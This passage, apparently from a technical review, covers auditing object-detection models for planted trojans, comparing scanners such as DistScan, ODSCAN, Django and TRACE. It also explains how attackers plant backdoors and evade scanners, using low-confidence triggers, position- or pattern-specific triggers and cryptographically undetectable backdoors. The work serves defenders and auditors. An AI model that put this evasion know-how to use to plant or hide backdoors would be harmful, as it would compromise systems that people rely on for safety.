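DistScan, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, computes its score without any example models. Its clean reference is each class's share of the labelled objects in the training data. Wang and colleagues observed that a detector learns how common each class is, and that the class shares of its pre-NMS predictions reflect this. Planting a trojan shifts those shares, even on images without the trigger.

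Changed labels would explain at least some of the shift. Suppose buses make up 2% of the objects in a training set, and an attacker stamps a trigger on 10% of the images and relabels every object in them as a bus. Nearly 12% of the training objects are then labelled as buses, while the class counts for the original data still give 2%. Wang and colleagues observed shifts in the expected direction. Misclassification and appearance trojans increased the target class's share, and trojans that hide a class reduced that class's share.

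The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred clean images.
2. Run the detector on them and keep every pre-NMS prediction with a confidence of at least 0.0005, a hundredth of the usual output threshold.
3. Count these predictions by class and divide each count by the total.
4. Divide the training data's class counts by their total in the same way.
5. Measure the difference between the two sets of shares, and flag the detector if it exceeds a threshold.

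The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let B be the shares in the detector's predictions, R the shares in the training data, and M the average of the two, class by class. Then

JS(B, R) = ½ Σ B·ln(B/M) + ½ Σ R·ln(R/M)

where both sums run over the classes. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two sets have no class in common. It stays finite when a class has a share of zero, and in Wang and colleagues' tests it separated the models better than three other distance measures.

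Here is an invented example with three classes and 10,000 predictions from each detector.

| | Car | Person | Bicycle | Divergence from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Clean detector | 58% | 31% | 11% | 0.0002 |
| Suspect | 45% | 25% | 30% | 0.033 |

For the suspect, M is 52.5% car, 27.5% person and 20% bicycle. The first sum is 0.45·ln(0.45/0.525) + 0.25·ln(0.25/0.275) + 0.30·ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.028. The second sum, which uses the training shares in place of the suspect's, is 0.037. The suspect's divergence is half their total, 0.033, which is more than 100 times the clean detector's. Any threshold between the two divergences would flag only the suspect.

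Bicycles account for about 80% of the suspect's divergence. An auditor could use this kind of breakdown by class to choose a target class for a trigger search. The search would also provide the demonstration that DistScan lacks.

### Choosing the images and the cut-off

The clean images have to resemble what the detector's classification component was trained on. A one-stage detector such as YOLOv5 learns to classify from whole images, so DistScan uses whole images. The second component of Faster R-CNN learns from regions that the first proposes, so Wang and colleagues cut out ten labelled objects of each class and resized them to a common size, which made 200 crops for VOC and 800 for COCO. When they used randomly chosen whole images, DistScan's average accuracy on Faster R-CNN models fell from 96% to 68% on VOC and from 95% to 69% on COCO.

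The confidence cut-off matters just as much for Faster R-CNN. Without one, the detector returns the same number of predictions for every class, so clean and trojaned models look identical. Raising the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 made no difference on VOC but reduced accuracy on COCO from 95% to 68%. YOLOv5 models were much less sensitive to the cut-off.

This sensitivity probably comes from the choice of crops, which show ten objects of every class. Correct labels alone would give each class an equal share, so any resemblance to the training data must come from the many wrong classes that the detector also predicts with very low scores. A higher cut-off removes those predictions first. An auditor with a different two-stage detector therefore can't assume that 0.0005 is still the right cut-off.

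### How well DistScan works

Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 models. For each pairing of a detector (YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN) with a dataset (VOC or COCO), they trained 18 clean models and 18 with each of three scene-level attacks. The attacks were global misclassification, from *BadDet*; Blinding, which makes all objects vanish; and Sponge, which fills the scene with false boxes.

DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%, with 98.1% on YOLOv5 and 95.8% on Faster R-CNN. Results were slightly worse on COCO. Wang and colleagues think this may be because COCO has more classes, some of which look alike.

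They got the 96.99% by using the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same models they were testing. An auditor with one suspect can't choose a threshold that way, but could set one from clean models alone, which they also tried.

In the reported results for 11 of the 12 combinations of attack, dataset and detector, the tuned threshold flagged none of the 18 clean models and caught 83% to 100% of the trojaned ones. A threshold equal to the highest score among those 18 clean models would therefore have caught at least as many. But another clean model of the same kind would have a 1 in 19 chance of scoring above it, and the auditor would first have to train the 18 clean detectors.

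The earlier filter, which required an mAP below 0.05 on triggered images, also left only very strong trojans in the test pool. Because mAP is an average over classes, a trojan that hides only people from a 20-class VOC detector can lower it by at most 0.05. The model's mAP would still be at least 0.55, so the filter would exclude it however reliably its trigger worked. Trojans planted with fewer poisoned images might also shift the class shares less. In the bus example, relabelling 1% of the images instead of 10% would raise the share of buses only from 2% to about 3%.

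Another test added 360 models, all trained on VOC, and included the attacks from *BadDet* that affect single objects and two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR. DistScan's average ROC-AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.97 in the main test. An average of 0.87 means that, given one clean and one trojaned model, it ranked them wrongly about one time in eight. ODSCAN averaged 0.58.

In the main test, ODSCAN flagged no models, so its accuracy was 50% for every attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its search for a local trigger that links one victim class to one target class. That can't fully explain why ODSCAN missed all 72 global misclassification trojans, because this attack has a target class and ODSCAN could have started from any victim class. In Cheng and colleagues' own tests of the same attack on synthetic street scenes, ODSCAN found 29 of 30 trojans.

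The triggers probably account for part of the difference. Wang and colleagues varied the triggers' size, position and pattern, but ran ODSCAN with its published settings, which assume a small trigger. They also describe ODSCAN as limited to patches of a single colour, although Cheng and colleagues used it to recover a small traffic sign. The result from Wang and colleagues therefore shows that ODSCAN can fail completely on unfamiliar triggers with its default settings, but not that a better-adjusted search would also fail.

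### Comparing two parts of the same detector

Both components of a two-stage detector process the same regions, so one may serve as a reference for the other. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) proposes looking for disagreement between them, a method known as module inconsistency analysis. For example, suppose a trojan affects only the second component, making it classify a person with a trigger as background. The first component still detects an object in that region.

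For region i, let rᵢ be the first component's score and pᵢ the second's. The method calculates

sᵢ = |rᵢ − pᵢ|

and discards every sᵢ below a small cut-off. The average of the rest is the model's score, and the method flags the model if it exceeds 0.58. For example, scores of 0.95 and 0.10 for a hidden person give a difference of 0.85. Because the average leaves out the regions where the components agree, it measures how strongly they disagree but not how often.

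Zhang tested Faster R-CNN and three related detectors on COCO, with five clean and five trojaned versions of each. The trojan made objects vanish when a white patch covered 1% of their area. Average scores were 0.46 to 0.55 for the clean detectors and 0.61 to 0.72 for the trojaned ones. The threshold of 0.58 separates all of these averages, but the gap is narrow enough that a slightly unusual clean detector could be flagged as trojaned.

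The published method also needs a trigger, because its algorithm takes images that carry one. An auditor could run it on clean images instead. Zhang scored the models on both clean and triggered images but reported only one "clean" and one "poisoned" average for each detector, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain without the patch. A patch in the middle of an object might also cause some disagreement in a clean detector, which the paired test described earlier would control for.

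Zhang also used the method to repair detectors, by resetting the component with the most disagreement to random weights and then fine-tuning the whole model on clean images. For Faster R-CNN, this raised average precision on triggered images from 0.088 to 0.285, but lowered it on clean images from 0.337 to 0.285. If resetting one component removes the trojan, that would be evidence that the trojan was concentrated there.

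But the two final scores are identical, as are the other five accuracy measures, both here and for all three related detectors. A patch on every object would normally change at least the third decimal, so the figures may come from a single set of images. The repair therefore provides little evidence for the method.

Wang and colleagues tested module inconsistency analysis on their Faster R-CNN models.

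| Scene-level attack and dataset | DistScan: accuracy | Module inconsistency: accuracy | DistScan: ROC-AUC | Module inconsistency: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False boxes (Sponge), VOC | 97.2% | 50.0% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| False boxes (Sponge), COCO | 91.7% | 50.0% | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Disappearance (Blinding), VOC | 100.0% | 88.9% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Disappearance (Blinding), COCO | 94.4% | 77.8% | 0.94 | 0.60 |
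| Global misclassification, VOC | 91.7% | 86.1% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Global misclassification, COCO | 100.0% | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Wang and colleagues report that DistScan beat the best applicable baseline by 27.32 percentage points on average. This matches the gap in the six rows above, where DistScan averages 95.8% and module inconsistency analysis 68.5%, so the lead applies to Faster R-CNN, not all 288 models. On COCO models with global misclassification, module inconsistency analysis falsely flagged 12 of the 18 clean detectors.

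Wang and colleagues explain that scene-level attacks corrupt both components at once, so the components no longer disagree. However, a ROC-AUC of 0.00 means that every detector with a Sponge trojan scored lower than every clean one, whereas a useless score would produce about 0.5. An auditor who flagged unusually low scores would have separated these models perfectly.

The disappearance results show a similar split. On VOC, 14 of the 18 trojaned models scored above all the clean models, and the ROC-AUC of 0.79 implies that the other four scored below almost all the clean models. A version that flags scores far from the clean average in either direction might therefore work much better, but it would need several clean detectors of the same design to establish that average.

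## Does a strong response prove a planted trojan?

A patch that reliably makes a detector fail is reason enough to reject the model, but it doesn't prove that someone planted a trojan, because patches can also fool clean detectors. The cause matters to an auditor who has to decide whether to warn the publisher's other customers or accuse the publisher of sabotage.

### Why patches fool clean models

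An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained network err. The attacker doesn't tamper with the training but searches for a weakness the network already has. An alteration confined to a small area is called an adversarial patch, and some patches work on many images. Reese and colleagues point out that such a patch and a trojan's trigger look much the same from outside, and that researchers have used adversarial patterns as triggers. NIST therefore trained the TrojAI models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable. False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, and the teams had to build filters against them.

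Trigger inversion is especially prone to this confusion, because attackers make adversarial patches with the same kind of search. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the search produced a patch that nobody had planted but that made the detector mistake one traffic sign for another in 60% of images. The two signs look alike, and the patch covered part of what distinguishes them. It also resembled the triggers that NIST used.

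Cheng and colleagues report that many patches reach an ASR above 50% on clean detectors. On trojaned detectors, their search often recovers only an approximate trigger, with an ASR of 50% to 70%. The two ranges overlap, so an auditor can't tell trojaned detectors from clean ones by ASR alone.

### The TrojAI study of natural trojans

A pattern that reliably fools a model, though nobody planted it, is often called a natural trojan. In their main study of the subject, Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies someone meant to manipulate the model. They wanted to know whether such weaknesses explain why scanners flag clean models.

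The study began with clean models that at least half of the teams' best programs had wrongly flagged as trojaned. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In Round 10, the only detector round in this part of the study, they made up 8 of the 72 clean models. When several programs flag the same clean model, the cause may be in the model, but the programs could also share a weakness.

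To look for a cause, Reese and colleagues compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random sets of models from the same round. In round 4, which used image classifiers, the candidates tended to have had the strongest adversarial training, which exposes a network to altered images so that it learns to resist them. In round 5, which used text models, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset, out of 11. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no trouble. The comparison also tested many settings at a 95% cut-off, so some may have passed by chance.

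Reese and colleagues next looked for the weaknesses directly, in the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. For each model, they optimised patches to cause a consistent wrong label, using images built almost exactly like the training images. They made five attempts per type of patch, each from a different random start.

| Position of the patch | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of the image | 48 of 256 pixels wide | High ASR on nearly all models |
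| Corner of the image | 32 pixels wide | Slightly lower, with more variation |
| Corner of the image | 16 pixels wide | Median attempt usually below 20% |
| On the sign | 50–75% of its area | High, but more varied than in the corner |
| On the sign | 35–50% of its area | Lower; the highest values came from trojaned models |
| On the sign | 5–15% of its area, like the planted triggers | More effective than small corner patches; the highest values came from trojaned models |

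A strong response to a large patch is weak evidence of a trojan, because the patch can act as a new sign and draw the classifier's attention away from the real one. The small patches on signs are more informative. Reese and colleagues examined those with an ASR above 80% on trojaned models. When the trojan acted on the class under attack, the search had often found it by accident. In those cases, 73% of the patches produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger, and most looked similar to it.

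Reese and colleagues removed the patches that shared a victim or target class with a planted trigger, and the remaining patches had similar success rates on clean and trojaned models. None of the remaining small patches on signs exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. The report's sentence about the 80% limit refers to patches that do share a class with a trigger, but this is probably a slip because it contradicts the preceding result. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different kind of attack, though natural weaknesses can still be strong enough to cause concern.

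This result supports treating a small patch with a very high ASR as evidence of a trojan, but an 80% cut-off wouldn't suit every detector. The tests used classifiers with some resistance to adversarial examples, and an ordinary downloaded model may have none. An 80% cut-off would also miss the many trojaned detectors for which ODSCAN recovers only a trigger with an ASR of 50% to 70%. The experiment also couldn't explain the teams' false alarms, since round 11 had just one candidate among 108 clean models.

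### Weaknesses learned from the training data

Some natural trojans are real features of a scene rather than patches. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on aerial images in which many schools but few military bases have football pitches. It may learn to associate a pitch with a school. An adversary could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it, without tampering with the model.

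To find such shortcuts, they compare a model's error rate on images of one class with and without some incidental feature. Let m of n images with the feature be wrong, and m′ of n′ images without it. With p = m/n, p′ = m′/n′ and p* = (m + m′)/(n + n′), the score is

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

which gives the difference in standard errors. They applied it to a classifier of satellite images with an accuracy of 67%, testing the hour, month, location and cloud cover. For military facilities, the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 differed from the rest of the day with a z of −14.3.

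That is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't mean the weakness is as powerful as a trigger. With 10,000 images in each group, error rates of 30% and 40% would give a z of about 15 in magnitude. The method also assumes that the features are independent. If images from a certain hour come mostly from certain regions, the region may be the real cause. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and leave for future work whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

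### ODSCAN's confidence rule

Cheng and colleagues use the detector's confidence to tell triggers from adversarial patches. ODSCAN flags a model only if a recovered trigger has an attack success rate of at least 0.6 and gives the target class an average confidence of at least 0.8. They reason that poisoning teaches a network to strongly associate the trigger with the target class, while an adversarial patch only pushes an object across the decision boundary. In their comparison, five recovered triggers on trojaned models had an average confidence above 0.95, and five patches on clean models averaged 0.8.

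The average for clean models equals the cut-off, so some natural patches will pass it. Cheng and colleagues tested the rule on 12 clean and 12 trojaned detectors.

| | Trojans caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR alone | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 83.3% |
| ASR and confidence | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 91.7% |

The gain of just over eight percentage points comes from three fewer false alarms and one more missed trojan. If the rule had no benefit and each of those four changes were equally likely to help or hurt, at least three would still be improvements 31% of the time. The rule probably helps, but 24 models are too few to tell how much.

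An attacker who knows the rule can also train a trojan to stay below its cut-off. Cheng and colleagues trained detectors to give the target class a confidence of only 0.8, 0.6 or 0.51 when the trigger was present. The triggers still worked every time, and so did the patterns that ODSCAN recovered, but the recovered patterns produced confidences of 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50, all below the published cut-off of 0.8.

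Cheng and colleagues still consider ODSCAN robust to this attack, because the confidence on a clean model was only 0.002. But that figure comes from a search that found no working patch. On clean models where a patch does work, the average confidence was 0.8, so lowering the cut-off to catch these trojans would bring back false alarms.

### Ordinary objects that behave like triggers

TRACE, the run-time method from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, faces a similar problem. One of its two tests relies on detectors' use of context, which makes a car on a road easier to recognise than a car in the sky. TRACE blends an image with different backgrounds and measures how much the confidence in each object varies. A false object produced by a trigger hardly depends on context, so the detector's confidence in it stays almost constant.

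Stop signs behave the same way. The paper calls them "natural backdoor objects" because they are so uniform in shape and colour that a clean detector recognises them almost anywhere. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its predicted class, using SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity. It ignores objects that score above 0.1 and takes the lowest variation among the rest as the image's result. A real stop sign is ignored because it resembles its reference, but a chessboard patch that the detector calls a person still counts because it doesn't look like one.

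The second test relies on the stop sign's stability. A trigger that makes objects vanish leaves no box whose confidence TRACE can measure, so TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions in the image. On a clean image, the detector finds the sign at almost every position. Near a disappearance trigger, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply, then recovers when the sign covers the trigger.

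TRACE averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 0.91 for separating clean from triggered images, depending on the detector and dataset. It scored below its average in every group when the trigger was a combination of ordinary objects. The similarity filter may contribute, since a real object used as a trigger would look like its reference picture.

In a model audit, TRACE's filter is a useful precaution but not a test for a trojan. It can remove a real stop sign from a list of candidate triggers, but it can't distinguish an adversarial patch from a planted trigger, because neither looks like the object the detector reports.

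### Running the same search on the reference

A clean reference model can separate some natural weaknesses from trojans, depending on where the patch came from. Suppose the auditor takes a patch from a published attack, designed without using either model, and stamps it on images for both detectors. If two signs are so alike that covering a corner confuses any detector, both models will fail and the excess effect will be close to zero. If only the suspect model fails, the weakness is specific to that model, which makes a trojan more likely.

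Comparing the suspect with the reference model is unfair if the auditor optimised the patch on the suspect. The search fits the patch to that network's particular weights over thousands of steps, so the patch will usually work better on the suspect than on the reference, even if both models are clean.

To see why, let S(p) and R(p) be the success rates of a patch p on the suspect and the reference, and let p_S and p_R be the best patches for each. Since p_R is the best patch for the reference, R(p_R) ≥ R(p_S). If both models are clean and come from the same training procedure, S(p_S) and R(p_R) are equal on average. The average of S(p_S) − R(p_S) therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only if p_S always works as well on the reference as p_R does.

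The remedy is to run the same optimisation on the reference and compare the two best results, S(p_S) − R(p_R). Here is an invented example with two clean detectors.

| | Patch optimised on the suspect | Patch optimised on the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the suspect | 70% | 12% |
| Success rate on the reference | 15% | 68% |

An auditor who tested only the first patch would see a gap of 55 points and might report a trojan. The second search shows that the reference is almost as easy to fool, since the gap is only 2 points when each model is tested with its own best patch. If the best patch for the reference had reached only 25%, the gap would be 45 points and the suspect would look much more suspicious.

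The searches on the suspect detector and the clean detector need the same images, patch sizes, class pairs, number of steps and number of random starts. Extra starts alone can raise the best result. Testing the suspect detector's patch on new images doesn't replace the search on the clean detector, because an adversarial patch can work on new images too.

Random patches can't replace the second search either. Reese and colleagues also tried black patches, random noise and unfamiliar signs on the round 11 models, and the optimised patches always did best. An optimised patch would therefore tend to rank above all the random ones even on a clean model.

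### How often an alarm is right

Even a scanner with few false alarms can be wrong most of the time when trojans are rare. Across the TrojAI training models, ODSCAN caught 95.35% of the trojaned detectors and flagged 5.88% of the clean ones. If a share π of all models is trojaned, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged model is trojaned:

P = 0.9535π / (0.9535π + 0.0588(1 − π))

| Share of models that are trojaned | Probability that a flagged model is trojaned |
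|---|---|
| 50%, roughly as in TrojAI | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

For example, if 1% of 10,000 downloaded models were trojaned, ODSCAN would flag about 95 of the 100 trojaned models and about 582 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of those 677 alarms, or about 14%, would be correct.

The false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 8 false alarms among 136 clean models. A 95% interval runs from about 3% to 11%, which would put the 14% chance that an alarm is right between 8% and 24%. The rate also varied by type of model. For SSD detectors trained on traffic signs, ODSCAN flagged 3 of 16 clean models and caught 87.5% of the trojaned ones. At those rates, if 1% of models were trojaned, an alarm would be right less than 5% of the time.

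No one knows what share of publicly downloadable models are trojaned, but an auditor may have reason to assume a higher figure, for example if another model from the same publisher contained a trojan. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a comparison with clean references confirms 90% of the trojaned models that ODSCAN flags and only 10% of the clean ones. Confirmation would then raise the probability that a flagged model is trojaned from 14% to about 60%. Repeating the ODSCAN scan would add much less evidence, since it would probably find the same natural patch.

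### Unsafe, trojaned or sabotaged

The low probabilities in the table apply only to the claim that a model is trojaned. ODSCAN flagged eight clean models, so each must have had a patch that worked on at least 60% of the test images with high confidence. Although these models had no trojan, they may have had a real weakness. If such a patch also works on new images, the auditor can report that the model is unsafe without knowing how rare trojans are.

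How unsafe the detector is depends on its use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a patch with an attack success rate just above 50% may not matter much for driving, where an attack may have to fool the detector continuously for some time. A baggage scanner may have only one chance to spot a weapon, so the same rate could be unacceptable. The auditor also has to check whether someone could place the patch in a real scene.

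To conclude that the model is trojaned, the auditor needs evidence that someone planted the response during training. A small trigger that succeeds almost every time supports this if the same search on comparable clean models finds nothing similar. Poisoned training images that contain the recovered pattern would be stronger evidence, but an auditor who only downloaded the model rarely has the training images.

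Even proof of a trojan wouldn't show that the publisher intended it. Reese and colleagues note that developers who train on internet data can't check every example, and that researchers have shown such data can be poisoned. The publisher may therefore be a victim of the attack. The detector's predictions can't identify who was responsible. For that, an investigator would need records of who supplied the data, who changed the labels and who had access to the training.

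## Does a failed search clear the model?

If an auditor stamps dozens of candidate triggers on images, runs a gradient search, and finds nothing, the detector could be clean, or it could have a trojan whose trigger differs from everything the auditor tried. Repeating the same tests on more images gives a better estimate of how well those triggers work, but it doesn't make an untested trigger any less likely.

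### What zero successes measure

Suppose an auditor stamps one patch on 60 images of people, and the detector still finds every person. If the patch's attack success rate (ASR) is p and the images are independent, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 4.9%, so the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the patch's ASR is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, so lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a success.

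Video frames are rarely independent. The test videos in *CIS-BA* run at 60 frames per second, so 60 consecutive frames show one second of an almost unchanged scene and provide little more evidence than a single trial.

The limit applies only to the conditions tested. If the auditor always put the patch in the same place, the limit doesn't apply to other places. If the auditor chose positions at random, it applies to the average ASR over all positions, which can be low even if the trigger works perfectly at one of them. For example, a trigger that works at only 1 of 144 positions has an average ASR of 0.7%, and 60 random placements would miss that position 66% of the time.

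### Triggers that need the right size and place

Some real trojans come close to this example. *DETOUR* compares two kinds of trigger on DETR detectors trained on COCO: an ordinary patch, which was always in the top-left corner of the training images, and a mug, which appeared at many positions, sizes and angles. It tests each trigger in the corner, then moves it across the image in steps of 50 pixels, which gives 144 positions.

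| Trojan effect | Patch: ASR in the corner | Patch: average over all positions | Mug: ASR in the corner | Mug: average over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global misclassification | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Appearance | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Disappearance | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |

An auditor who stamped the misclassification patch at 60 random positions would expect about three successes, which could be mistaken for ordinary errors. Retesting each successful position on new images would help, because the patch would work about 85% of the time in the corner, while a chance error would rarely recur.

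The corner patch also has some effect at nearby positions. In a smaller DETR model, the average ASR in the 80-by-80-pixel area around the corner ranged from 12.8% for the smallest patches to 51.3% for the largest, compared with around 4% over the whole image. Small patches therefore need a finer grid of test positions than large ones.

ASR also depends on the size of the patch. A patch that was 50 pixels wide in training had an ASR of 87% at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. An auditor who has to guess the size should therefore choose a patch that is too large rather than too small, as long as it doesn't hide the object.

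Trigger size also explains part of an earlier result from *BadDet+*, in which a disappearance attack trained with triggers of a single size erased only 32% to 38% of objects. The triggers in that test scaled with the objects. When the test triggers matched the training size, the same models erased 51% to 62% of objects. For models trained with triggers of random sizes, the erasure rate differed by no more than about two percentage points between the two tests.

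The results on position may not apply equally to all detectors. A convolutional network, such as the one in SSD, applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a patch produces similar features wherever it is. This may help explain why ODSCAN, which searches only near objects, found 29 of 30 global misclassification trojans in SSD, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 models. DETR's transformer, by contrast, also uses information about position.

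A trigger that works in only one place is less useful to an attacker who has to fool a camera, because they can't control exactly where it appears in the image. A trigger that works almost anywhere suits this attacker better, but it is also easier for an auditor to activate. An auditor who thought to test a mug would have exposed the trojan in *DETOUR* with nearly any placement. Triggers that need an exact position remain a threat when attackers can edit the image itself, for example when the detector processes pictures that users upload.

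### Triggers that need the exact pattern

Some TrojAI triggers stop working after even a slight change, and Cheng and colleagues warn that attackers can deliberately train models to behave this way. A stamped copy of the trigger with a slightly different shape or texture may then do nothing, so a search has few partial successes to guide it.

An auditor can't shorten the list of triggers to try by assuming that attackers prefer certain colours. *BadDet+* compares disappearance trojans triggered by blue, green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares. Every colour worked on both types of detector in this test, with an attack success rate between 84% and 99%.

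It helps to record how far each candidate trigger was varied. A report that "a red square had no effect" could mean that testers tried one shade at one size, or 20 shades at five sizes. Only the second test would be evidence against a trojan triggered by a slightly different red square.

### Relations between ordinary objects

Some triggers have no pattern to reconstruct. In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. It is present when the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the umbrella's box extends beyond the person's on both sides. The trojan makes the detector either miss the person or report a stop sign.

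In six videos of a person under an umbrella, the attacks had average success rates of 98.8% to 99.7% on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 detectors. The person stood between 1 and 17 metres from the camera, in light ranging from indoor lamps to strong sun. The average success rates were still 95.4% to 98.0% in three more videos, which varied the umbrella's position and included a different person and a different umbrella.

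An auditor who pasted an umbrella beside a person would probably see nothing unusual. In frames that didn't meet the condition, the trojans activated only 0.5% to 3.9% of the time on average. The highest rate in a single video was 11%, and the false activations there came from frames that almost met the condition. So a weak response to a pair of objects is a reason to try other arrangements of the same pair.

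It's unclear whether a gradient search would find this trojan. *CIS-BA* argues that its attack evades Django, because Django assumes a local, visible and fixed trigger, but reports no scan results. ODSCAN found 39 of 40 trojans triggered by pairs of ordinary objects, so a patch resembling an umbrella might work here too, but it would have to be wider than the person. ODSCAN's default search area is only 6% as wide as the image, so the patch would be wide enough only for people who are small or far away.

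Such a trojan may be easier to find another way, since ordinary photographs already contain its trigger. Of the 118,287 COCO training images, 1,779 (1.5%) show a person and an umbrella in the required arrangement. At the same rate, about 75 of the 5,000 validation images would show it too. The detector should fail on most of these, but the trojans lowered validation mAP by at most 0.9 points because so few objects are affected.

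An auditor could therefore group a detector's errors by the objects that appear together. With 80 classes, there are 3,160 pairs. For each pair, the auditor would compare how often the suspect detector and a clean reference detector miss or mislabel one of the objects when the other overlaps it. People under umbrellas should stand out, although the auditor would need to correct for making 3,160 comparisons. This method wouldn't detect a combination that is absent from the auditor's images.

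### Triggers that affect the whole scene

Scene-level trojans are hard to find for a different reason. The right trigger would produce false boxes or missing objects that are obvious in the detection counts, but the auditor has to find that trigger first. Sponge and Blinding, two scene-level attacks used to test DistScan, come from *Detector Collapse*, which Hangtao Zhang and colleagues published in 2024.

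The trigger is hard to find because ODSCAN and Django both start from pairs of victim and target classes. Wang and colleagues point out that Sponge has no particular target class and Blinding has no particular victim class, so there may be no pair that stands out. In their tests, ODSCAN still missed every scene-level trojan when they increased the number of optimisation rounds from 30 to 100.

An auditor could instead search for a pattern that changes the total non-background confidence across all boxes. Raising the total would target Sponge, and lowering it would target Blinding. This would take two searches instead of one for every pair of classes. As with any optimised pattern, the auditor would have to run the same searches on a clean reference model. DistScan is another option if the class counts of the training data are available.

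### Pasted patches and real ones

Most audits paste candidate triggers into digital images, but in deployment a trigger may be on a real object in front of a camera. *BadDet+* cites a 2024 traffic-sign study by Doan and colleagues as its evidence that pasted triggers transfer poorly to the physical world.

*BadDet+* tests this further with Doan and colleagues' photographs of real signs with a blue square attached. Each cell lists the ASR with pasted triggers, then the ASR in the photographs. UBA is an older disappearance attack.

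| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification from *BadDet* | 93% → 80% | 96% → 94% | 94% → 80% | 97% → 82% |
| Disappearance from *BadDet+* | 94% → 60% | 95% → 62% | 98% → 85% | 93% → 66% |
| Disappearance from UBA | 62% → 15% | 4% → 1% | 28% → 27% | 65% → 38% |

These results are less discouraging for attackers than Doan and colleagues' conclusion. The misclassification attack lost at most 15 points, and the newer disappearance attack still hid most signs. But as on COCO, the misclassification attack often just added a false label. Faster R-CNN still output the correct class for 99% of the photographed signs.

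For trojans of this kind, pasted patches are usually the more sensitive test, so finding no trigger with printed patches doesn't clear a detector that will process edited digital images. A physical test may be more sensitive for a trojan trained on photographs of a real object, because a flat pasted copy lacks the object's shadows and changes of angle. If the detector will be used with a camera, the auditor should test at least the most plausible candidate triggers as real objects, at several distances and in different light.

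### Trojans designed to evade a scanner

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can try to train a trojan that it misses. Django gives more weight to boxes whose confidence in the target class is rising, so Shen and colleagues tested trojans that raise this confidence only slightly. They trained SSD detectors on five traffic signs, with a trigger meant to make the detector classify one sign as another with a confidence of 0.80, 0.60 or 0.51. The next table gives the ASR when counting only boxes above a certain confidence. Django flags a model if its score reaches 0.8.

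| Intended confidence | ASR, boxes above 0.1 | ASR, boxes above 0.6 | ASR, boxes above 0.8 | Django's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 40.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.51 | 100% | 57.3% | 4.5% | 0.6 |

Django detected the first two trojans and missed the third. A cut-off of 0.5 would have detected all three, and the clean detector in this test scored 0. But many patches have an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% on clean detectors, so a lower cut-off could cause more false alarms.

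An attacker who evades the scanner gets a less reliable trojan. The third trojan works less than 5% of the time if the user ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.8, but it always works if the user accepts boxes above 0.1. The danger of the missed trojan therefore depends on the deployed system's confidence threshold.

ODSCAN's search recovered working triggers in a similar test, but their confidence was below its published cut-off (see the previous section). An auditor who sees only the final verdict of "clean" would not know that the search had found a working trigger. An audit report should therefore include the best trigger found for each pair of classes, with its ASR and confidence, even if none passed the cut-offs.

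### Trojans that no efficient search can find

Improving the search won't always work, although each missed trigger so far has suggested a way to do it. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can give a classifier a trojan that no efficient search by queries will find. Someone with a secret key can slightly alter any input to change its classification. Without the key, finding even one input on which the trojaned and original models differ would take an infeasible amount of computing.

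This holds even if the auditor can query the original model, which would be the best possible clean reference. In the paired test, both models would give the same answer to every image the auditor could realistically find, so the excess effect would always be zero. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security.

The theorem shows that such trojans are possible but doesn't show that they are common. The trojans in the TrojAI detectors came from poisoned training images, and the scanners found most of them. The method in the proof requires control of the model itself, so an attacker who can only add images to someone else's training set couldn't use it.

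The guarantee that comparison with the original model won't reveal the trojan also applies only when the auditor is limited to queries. An auditor who can inspect the weights might notice the added mechanism. The same paper describes trojans that stay hidden even from someone with full access to the model, but only in certain simple networks with randomly chosen features, which differ greatly from an SSD or Faster R-CNN detector. The proofs concern classifiers, and the altered input has to be exact, so printing and photographing it would probably destroy the effect. The theorem is therefore most relevant to models that receive digital files from people the user doesn't trust.

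### How much a failed search should reassure

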